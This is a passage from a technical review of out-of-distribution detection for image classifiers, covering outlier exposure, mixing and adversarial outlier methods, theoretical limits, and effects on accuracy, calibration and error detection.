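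### Mixing outliers with known images

Even a set of two million varied photographs can leave out the inputs that matter most. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (*Mixture Outlier Exposure*, 2021) trained classifiers to identify types of aircraft, car, butterfly and bird. Each classifier learned between 90 and 200 types, and the researchers held back between 12 and 55 others from the same dataset as near-OOD tests. A bird classifier, for example, had to reject species it had never seen.

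The training outliers were web photographs from WebVision. The researchers removed 491,000 pictures related to any of the four subjects, which left 1.9 million. When they plotted the images by their features in an ordinary classifier, the WebVision pictures surrounded the unrelated test images but missed much of the area the new types occupied.

Their method, MixOE, fills this gap by blending each outlier with an ID image. It draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and makes a new image and target:

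image = λ × ID image + (1 − λ) × outlier

target = λ × one-hot label + (1 − λ) × uniform distribution

Suppose the known classes are cat, dog and truck, and the blend is 60% dog photograph and 40% outlier. The target is then about 13% cat, 73% dog and 13% truck. As λ falls from 1 to 0, the target moves smoothly from complete confidence to a uniform distribution. A second version pastes part of one image into the other instead of blending every pixel, and sets the target the same way.

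This target has the same form as the ideal output of a uniform-target network, with λ in place of p(i|x). The method would also work with an extra class, where the target in this example would be 60% "dog" and 40% "unknown". Zhang and colleagues used the uniform version.

The table gives the share of test outliers that each detector rejects when it accepts 95% of ID images, averaged over three ways of choosing the held-back types. The MixOE figures are for the pasting version. "Unrelated" images come from the other three datasets, such as photos of cars given to the bird classifier.

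| Known classes | New types, ordinary | New types, OE | New types, MixOE | Unrelated, ordinary | Unrelated, OE | Unrelated, MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 21.4% | 20.1% | 29.5% | 71.2% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Cars | 56.1% | 52.5% | 68.9% | 87.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Butterflies | 32.8% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 88.5% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| Birds | 22.4% | 21.4% | 26.7% | 68.7% | 98.0% | 91.9% |

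OE greatly improved the detection of unrelated images but was slightly worse than ordinary training at detecting new types in all four cases. MixOE improved both, though for birds it was worse than OE at detecting unrelated images. It still accepted almost three-quarters of the unfamiliar bird species, so mixing reduces the near-OOD problem but leaves it far from solved.

Blending ID images only with each other also helped with new types, but by less, and it rarely helped with unrelated images. Combining that method with separate OE training sometimes made detection much worse than ordinary training. A blend of two known classes can have features close to those of an outlier, but the combined method trains the classifier to be confident in two classes on the blend and to give a uniform output on the outlier, so the training targets conflict.

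MixOE does not outperform OE on every benchmark. In Wan and colleagues' OpenOOD tests with CIFAR-10, its far-OOD FPR95 was more than twice OE's. Blended images may train the classifier well on inputs near the known classes but less well on those farther away.

Zhang and colleagues also question whether some near-OOD tests have a right answer. CIFAR-10 has a cat class and CIFAR-100 has a leopard class. A user might want a cat classifier to reject a leopard, or to recognise it as a kind of cat. This ambiguity largely disappears with bird species, because the known classes are so specific that another species clearly belongs to none of them.

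### Searching for outliers the network gets wrong

Other methods alter the outliers to find weak points in the current network. Diversified Outlier Exposure (DivOE), which Jianing Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2023, extrapolates from the given outliers by changing them in several small steps that increase the outlier loss. It then trains the network on the altered outliers. With a uniform target, the steps search for nearby inputs on which the network is still too confident.

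Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), which Qizhou Wang and colleagues proposed in the same year, applies this idea to the whole distribution of outliers. It trains the network against the worst distribution that can be reached by moving the training outliers a limited average distance. Raising that limit can cover more kinds of unseen outlier. But if the outliers move too far, they may resemble known classes, and the network would then learn to be less confident on inputs that it should accept.

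A search of this kind protects only against the kinds of outliers it can find. Chen and colleagues' ATOM, which also trains on altered outliers, resisted deliberate attacks but did badly on near-OOD images. Small changes to a web photograph's pixels make it harder for the network, but they don't turn it into a picture of something close to the known classes, such as an unfamiliar kind of truck.

Vernekar and colleagues used an autoencoder to make outliers directly from in-distribution images. Their method needs no separate outlier collection, but it too helped little with unseen classes from the same dataset.

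### The argument that classifiers measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues go further and argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers have a basic flaw. Training only requires a classifier to learn features that distinguish its known classes from each other, not features that separate all of them from everything else.

They demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell cars from trucks. It confidently classified dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. Another network, trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, gave dogs nearly the same features as cats. A detector that measured how far an input's features were from those of the known classes separated dogs from ID images with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

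Their other main objection is that uncertainty about the class differs from uncertainty about whether an input is ID. Many photographs in ImageNet show several objects, so a classifier is often unsure which label to give them. When Li and colleagues compared these ID photographs with images of classes outside ImageNet's standard thousand, detectors based on the logits had an AUROC of only about 60%. The euro coins showed the same confusion, which can persist even in an ideal network trained with a uniform target.

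All these networks were trained without outliers, so the results don't show that training with outliers would fail. Li and colleagues separately argue that an OE network is unsuited to the task even after training on outliers, because its only possible answers are still the known classes. This objection is sound where class uncertainty matters, as with the coins. But it concerns what the output can represent, and a network with that limitation could still give low confidence on most unseen outliers.

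They conclude that OE is sensitive to the choice of outliers because it failed on MNIST digits in their own CIFAR-10 test. That is reasonable, but detection improved on most of the six test sets, so the test only weakly supports the stronger claim that the whole approach is misguided.

An extra class avoids the objection about possible answers, and Li and colleagues call it the most natural way to correct the flaw. But they argue that it works only when the training outliers closely resemble the test outliers. To show this, they trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. In tests on the remaining classes, the network recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the known classes.

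This is a very narrow test, because two kinds of outlier had to represent everything except keyboards and porcupines. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that using 30 classes of outlier instead of ten made a large difference. The experiment also had no version with a uniform target, so it can't show that the extra class generalises less well than OE.

The measure of similarity adds another uncertainty, because Li and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to compare the names of the classes rather than the images. The word "mouse" may count as close to "keyboard" because both are computer equipment, but the mice in CIFAR-100 are animals.

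They also argue that such an extra class is unrealistic for self-driving cars, because the unfamiliar objects are different each time. The street-scene experiments by Ilyas and colleagues offer some evidence against this, because their detectors still found real objects of kinds missing from the synthetic training outliers.

### Looking at features instead of outputs

If the outputs mix two kinds of uncertainty, a detector could use the network's features instead. Li and colleagues tested how much information those features contain. They took networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to separate the features of ID images from those of the test outliers. A normal detector has no access to the test outliers, so they call this classifier an "oracle".

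With DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pre-trained on internet images, even the oracle's AUROC was more than five points short of 100% on ImageNet images and outliers from related classes. Li and colleagues call this shortfall "irreducible", but their experiment doesn't establish that. The oracle is a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might find differences that it misses. Training with outliers can also change the features, which the oracle experiment keeps fixed.

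Their results show why choosing the right features is hard. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most, and kept the number of directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than ten points on average, but choosing that number required the test outliers. The 32 directions that helped with one set of outliers made detection significantly worse on surface patterns (Textures) and on photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist).

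A method that looks for outliers in a chosen part of feature space therefore has much the same problem as OE and the extra class. Someone has to decide which differences matter before knowing which outliers will appear.

Broader training can reduce the problem. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the related test classes came, were much better at detection. Li and colleagues acknowledge that seeing similar examples in pre-training makes MSP much more effective. This supports their view that coverage is essential, but also shows that a standard classifier can detect near-OOD images well when its training covers them.

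Faults in a benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a test suite that included one of the classifier's own training classes among its "outliers". Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper calls its result complementary to the position paper's, because it also found a gap between an oracle and detectors that never see outliers. But its example shows that a poor near-OOD score does not always reflect a basic limit of the method.

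### What can be proved

The position paper relies on arguments and experiments. The impossibility theorems come from Fang and colleagues, who use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework in which a problem is learnable if some algorithm can, with high probability, get close to the best possible performance given enough data. They derive a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet and use it to prove the theorems. They note that some of their assumptions may not hold in practice.

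A small example shows how such an impossibility can arise. Suppose 80% of ID images are sharp and 20% are blurred. In one possible world every outlier is also blurred, and in another every outlier is random static. The table gives the error rate of two detectors when half of the test inputs are outliers.

| Detector | Outliers are blurred | Outliers are static |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts blurred images, rejects static | 50% | 0% |
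| Rejects both | 10% | 10% |

The best detector is different in each world, but the ID images are identical. An algorithm given only ID images can't identify which world they came from, however many it gets. The difficulty comes from the blurred images, which could belong to either group.

Garov and Chaudhuri provide algorithms for every setting where they prove detection is learnable. But their looser definition of learnability doesn't help in this example, because no amount of in-distribution data distinguishes the two worlds.

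Training outliers would be enough to teach a network which inputs to reject if they were the same kind as the outliers it met in use. Otherwise, they could lead it to the worst choice of what to accept. For example, a network trained with static as its outliers could learn to accept blurred images, and would then make errors on half of the test inputs if the real outliers were blurred.

A general bound makes the dependence on the training outliers precise. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test sources give to any set of inputs, a measure called total variation distance. For any detector,

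share of test outliers accepted ≤ share of new training-type outliers accepted + d

If a detector accepts 1% of new outliers from the training source and d is 0.05, it accepts at most 6% of the test outliers. This bound holds whether the detector was trained with a uniform target, an extra class or any other method.

For real image collections, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. After training on OpenImages, Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector using s1 accepted almost no new OpenImages photographs but 72% of CIFAR-100 images. The distance d between the two datasets must therefore be at least about 0.72, so the bound would allow a detector that rejected every OpenImages photograph to accept 72% of CIFAR-100 images. OE accepted 54% of CIFAR-100 images but only 10% of house numbers, although house numbers also look very different from most OpenImages photographs. A bound based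 only on the distance between datasets can't explain why a network generalises to one unfamiliar dataset and fails on another. Generalisation depends on which features the network learns, and so far it can only be measured by experiment.

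## Effects on accuracy and calibration

Training on outliers can also make a classifier less accurate on images of its known classes, or its confidence may no longer match how often it is right. This match, called calibration, depends on the test data. A confidence of 76% can be too low when every input is in-distribution (ID) but correct when some inputs are outliers. Accuracy, calibration on ID inputs alone and calibration on mixed inputs therefore need separate measurements.

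### Accuracy on the known classes

The table gives the percentage of ID test images that each network classifies correctly. The rows with standard deviations come from Wan and colleagues, whose extra-class method is OCL. The other rows come from Bitterwolf and colleagues.

| Known classes | Training outliers | Ordinary training | OE | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 95.06 ± 0.30 | 94.63 ± 0.26 | 93.83 ± 0.32 |
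| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 77.25 ± 0.10 | 76.84 ± 0.42 | 75.96 ± 0.20 |
| ImageNet-200 | other ImageNet classes | 86.37 ± 0.08 | 85.78 ± 0.12 | 86.27 ± 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 95.16 | 95.06 | 95.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 77.16 | 77.19 | 77.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 94.84 | 95.74 | 95.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 75.96 | 76.73 | 75.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 94.84 | 94.80 | 94.51 |
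| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 75.96 | 75.78 | 75.21 |
| Nine animal groups | other ImageNet classes | 96.34 | 97.10 | 97.50 |

Neither target consistently reduces accuracy more than the other. With TIN-597, the extra class lowers accuracy by 1.2 to 1.3 points, well beyond the variation between runs, while OE lowers it on CIFAR-100 by about one standard deviation. On ImageNet-200, however, OE reduces accuracy more than the extra class does. With OpenImages, neither target changes accuracy much. The extra class's 0.4-point lead over OE on CIFAR-100 comes from single runs and could easily be chance, since the averages over five runs were 77.30 ± 0.35 for the extra class and 77.13 ± 0.23 for OE.

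Two papers make claims about accuracy that are stronger than their own figures support. Wan and colleagues write that outlier training often harms accuracy, particularly with an extra class, but in their results training with an extra class gave higher accuracy than OE on ImageNet-200. Bitterwolf and colleagues write that all their outlier-trained methods were more accurate than the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, but in their results OE was 0.1 points below it and energy fine-tuning was one point below.

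The results are probably mixed partly because the network learns features from the outliers, and these may or may not help with the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain their gains this way. The explanation also fits their house-number experiment, where accuracy fell slightly, since a network learns little about animals and vehicles from house numbers. It doesn't explain the losses with TIN-597, which consists of photographs of objects. But the two studies also used different networks, and the OpenImages runs had stronger image augmentation and almost nine million outliers. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

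The training schedule also affects accuracy. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained CIFAR-10 classifier with OE, its error rate rose slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. When they trained with OE from the start, using the same target and source of outliers, the error rate fell to 4.26%.

An extra class can also lower measured accuracy because of how researchers count correct answers. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat 35% for "cat", 15% for "dog", 10% for "truck" and 40% for "unknown". It is wrong if "unknown" counts as an answer and right if only the known classes do. The counting method can't explain every loss, though. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) counted only the known classes, and adding an extra class still lowered their CIFAR-100 accuracy from 73.3% to 71.4%.

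The difference in accuracy is much larger when labels are scarce. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the labels from 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained with OpenImages as outliers. Outlier exposure (OE) reached an accuracy of 72.5%, and a network with a separate yes/no output reached 86.7%. The yes/no output could still learn from the unlabelled images, which neither OE nor an extra class can use directly. This also helped the classifier, because it shares most of its layers with the yes/no output.

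### How the outlier weight lowers confidence

When an input could be either in-distribution or an outlier, a higher weight on the outlier loss lowers the probability an ideal network gives to its being in-distribution. With a uniform target, this moves the network's output for each of the K classes towards 1/K, even if the input is in-distribution.

The table shows how a ten-class classifier's ideal outputs for one input change with the relative weight of the two losses. The input has an 80% probability of being in-distribution (ID) when the losses have equal weight. If it is ID, its most likely class has a probability of 95%.

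| Outlier weight | Probability of being ID | Uniform target: top class | Extra class: top known class | Extra class: "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.9% | 85.6% | 84.4% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 28.6% | 34.3% | 27.1% | 71.4% |

The same known class has the highest output in every row, so in theory the weight changes the confidence but not the choice between known classes. A real network makes small errors, which are more likely to change that choice as the gaps between classes shrink. If the two most likely classes of an equally doubtful input had probabilities of 55% and 40%, the gap between their outputs would be 12 percentage points at a weight of 1 and about 4 at a weight of 10.

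In practice, accuracy seems fairly robust to moderate changes in the weight. When Bitterwolf and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 2, CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed between 76.9% and 77.6% for both targets, with no clear trend. Accuracy does not measure confidence, however, which can fall a long way before the top class changes.

### When lower confidence is correct

The row with a weight of 1 shows why a drop in confidence can be either a fault or proper caution. With a uniform target, the top class gets 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2/10 = 0.78. With an extra class, it gets 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and "unknown" gets 0.20. Dividing 0.76 by the 0.80 left for the known classes recovers the original 0.95, which is equivalent to dropping the extra logit and applying softmax to the others.

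Suppose 100 such inputs arrive in the same mixture as in training. About 80 are ID, and the classifier gets 76 of those right. The other 20 are outliers, and every prediction on them is wrong. Accuracy is therefore 76%, which matches the extra-class network's confidence, while the uniform-target network's confidence is two points too high. If all 100 inputs are ID, the classifier gets 95 right. Both networks' confidence is then far too low, and the recovered 95% is correct.

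Most real uses fall somewhere between these cases. Training with equal weights treats outliers as half of all inputs, but a deployed system might meet one outlier for every 99 ID inputs. The odds that this input is ID would then be 396 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and the prediction would be right 94.8% of the time. With an extra class, a user who knows roughly how common outliers are can correct for this by multiplying the odds of "not unknown", here by 99.

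The uniform target doesn't allow this, because a classifier trained with it could also assign 78% confidence to an ambiguous image that is certainly in-distribution, and for that image 78% is correct.

Temperature scaling, the usual remedy for poor calibration, has the same difficulty. It applies a single temperature T to every input, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out ID images. If the other nine classes are equally likely, a T of about 0.67 raises the 78% in the example to 95%. But the same T raises a 95% that was already correct on a clearly ID image to 99.6%, so it can correct confidence on average without correcting it for both kinds of image.

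The problem affects mainly ID images that resemble the training outliers. For other ID images, the probability of being ID is close to one, so either target leaves the confidence nearly unchanged. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless found that training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with OE markedly lowered its average confidence in correct predictions. Some reduction could improve calibration, since ordinary networks are often overconfident, but average confidence has to be compared with accuracy to tell whether this one did.

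### Calibration when half the inputs are outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers and fine-tuned a copy of each with outlier exposure (OE). They chose a temperature for each network using held-out training images, then compared the networks on equal numbers of in-distribution (ID) images and outliers, counting every prediction on an outlier as wrong.

Their main measure is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. To compute it, they sort the predictions by confidence into groups of about 100 and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a group has an average confidence of 90% and 80 of its 100 predictions are right, the gap is ten percentage points. They then square these gaps, average them and take the square root, so large gaps count heavily.

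| Known classes | Ordinary | With OE | Ordinary, rescaled | With OE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 22.3% | 4.8% | 20.8% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% | 17.8% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% | 14.4% | 8.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% | 11.9% | 6.9% |

OE reduces the error by more than 40% in every case. The rescaled columns use the formula that turns a confidence of 1/K into zero. This formula would change the 78% in the worked example to 75.6%, close to the correct 76%, so rescaling removes most of the credit that a uniform target gives for lucky guesses. Rescaling makes little difference with 100 or 200 classes, where that credit is at most one percentage point.

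These results show that OE improves calibration when outliers are common, but not how it affects calibration on ID images alone, because the measure combines both halves. A classifier with 95% accuracy and 95% confidence on ID images, but 60% confidence on outliers, would have an RMS calibration error of 42% on an equal mixture. Another with the same accuracy, but 85% confidence on ID images and 15% on outliers, would have an error of only 13%, despite being worse calibrated on ID images. Choosing the temperature on ID images makes such a trade-off less likely in the OE experiment, but doesn't rule it out.

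The experiment also had no extra-class network, so it can't show which target gives better calibration. The paper's appendix reports a further improvement from training with outliers from the start, but the two calibration errors it gives, 9.50% and 6.15%, are identical to the FPR95 figures beside them and were probably copied by mistake.

### Finding the classifier's own mistakes

A user may also want to know which predictions on ID images are wrong. This requires the classifier to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, even if its confidence is poorly calibrated. Zhu and colleagues tested whether OE helps with this, using 300,000 web pictures from which all images of CIFAR classes had been removed.

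The table compares ordinary training with OE, both scored by MSP. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. FPR95 is the share of wrong predictions that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the correct ones.

| Known classes | Network | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, OE | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
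| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 43.3% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 93.1% | 93.1% | 30.2% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 93.1% | 91.4% | 38.6% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 84.9% | 83.8% | 65.7% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 88.5% | 86.4% | 56.6% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 86.2% | 84.3% | 62.8% | 70.4% |

Outlier exposure raises FPR95 by four to nine points in all six comparisons. Its effect on AUROC is smaller, and negligible for two of the CIFAR-10 networks. The harm is therefore concentrated at thresholds where the detector has to accept nearly all the correct predictions.

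Zhu and colleagues attribute this to OE squeezing the confidence of ID images into a narrower range and packing the features of each class more tightly, which discards information about how hard each image is. The narrower range alone can't explain the effect, because AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how the images are ranked by confidence.

The ideal outputs suggest how the ranking itself could change. Suppose one ID image is an unusual but unmistakable truck, with a 60% probability of being ID and a 98% probability of being a truck if it is. Another is a typical photograph of an animal that is 70% likely to be a cat. With ten classes and a uniform target, the truck gets a confidence of 63% and the cat 70%, although the truck prediction is much more likely to be right. The highest known-class probability of an extra-class network puts them in the same wrong order, at 59% and 70%. Dividing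 by the total for the known classes corrects the order, giving 98% and 70%. In theory, then, these recovered probabilities can identify an extra-class network's mistakes, and its "unknown" probability can identify outliers.

Results with other scores also suggest that detecting outliers and finding mistakes need different information. On the same ordinary Wide ResNet, scoring by energy instead of MSP lowered the AUROC for finding mistakes from 93.1% to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.5% to 85.1% on CIFAR-100. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which can be high for an image that could belong to either of two classes but clearly belongs to no other.

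### Labels that mix a known class with "unknown"

Zhu and colleagues' method, OpenMix, blends outliers with labelled images as MixOE does, but assigns the outlier's share of the target to an extra class. A blend of 60% dog photograph and 40% outlier therefore gets a target of 60% "dog" and 40% "unknown".

This target trains the network to lower its confidence in "dog" when the evidence for a dog is weaker, without making any other known class more likely. Many of a classifier's mistakes probably involve images with only weak evidence for the predicted class, so lower confidence on such images could help to identify the mistakes. At test time the network predicts only known classes, and its confidence is the highest probability among them.

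The next table shows the separate effects of blending and the extra class on a ResNet-110. The "average error" is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible acceptance rates. Unlike AUROC, it also rises when the classifier makes more mistakes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, average error | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 0.95% | 84.9% | 8.9% |
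| Uniform target (OE) | 90.0% | 1.01% | 83.8% | 10.3% |
| Extra class | 91.2% | 0.96% | 85.5% | 9.4% |
| Blends, uniform target | 87.1% | 1.24% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Blends, extra class (OpenMix) | 92.1% | 0.63% | 85.8% | 7.4% |

A network trained with the extra class ranks its mistakes slightly better than one trained ordinarily or with OE. On CIFAR-100 its average error is still higher than the ordinary network's, because its accuracy is almost two points lower. Blending lowers AUROC with the uniform target but raises it with the extra class, so the choice of target clearly matters for ranking mistakes.

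OpenMix also raised accuracy, from 94.3% to 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.3% to 75.8% on CIFAR-100. Blending probably accounts for much of the gain, since Mixup, which blends labelled images with each other, raised a Wide ResNet's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.9% to 96.7%. But Mixup lowered the AUROC for finding mistakes from 93.1% to 90.8%, whereas OpenMix raised it to 94.8%. Blending alone therefore doesn't explain why OpenMix is better at finding mistakes.

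OpenMix is much weaker than OE at detecting outliers. On six sets of test outliers for the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, the average FPR95 was 40.8% with ordinary training, 16.9% with OpenMix and 3.5% with OE. Zhu and colleagues present OpenMix as a unified method for both tasks, and it improves on ordinary training in both, but a user who expects many distant outliers and few classification errors would do better with OE. The six test sets contain only textures, house numbers and scenes, so they don't test which method is better at rejecting unfamiliar objects that resemble the known classes.
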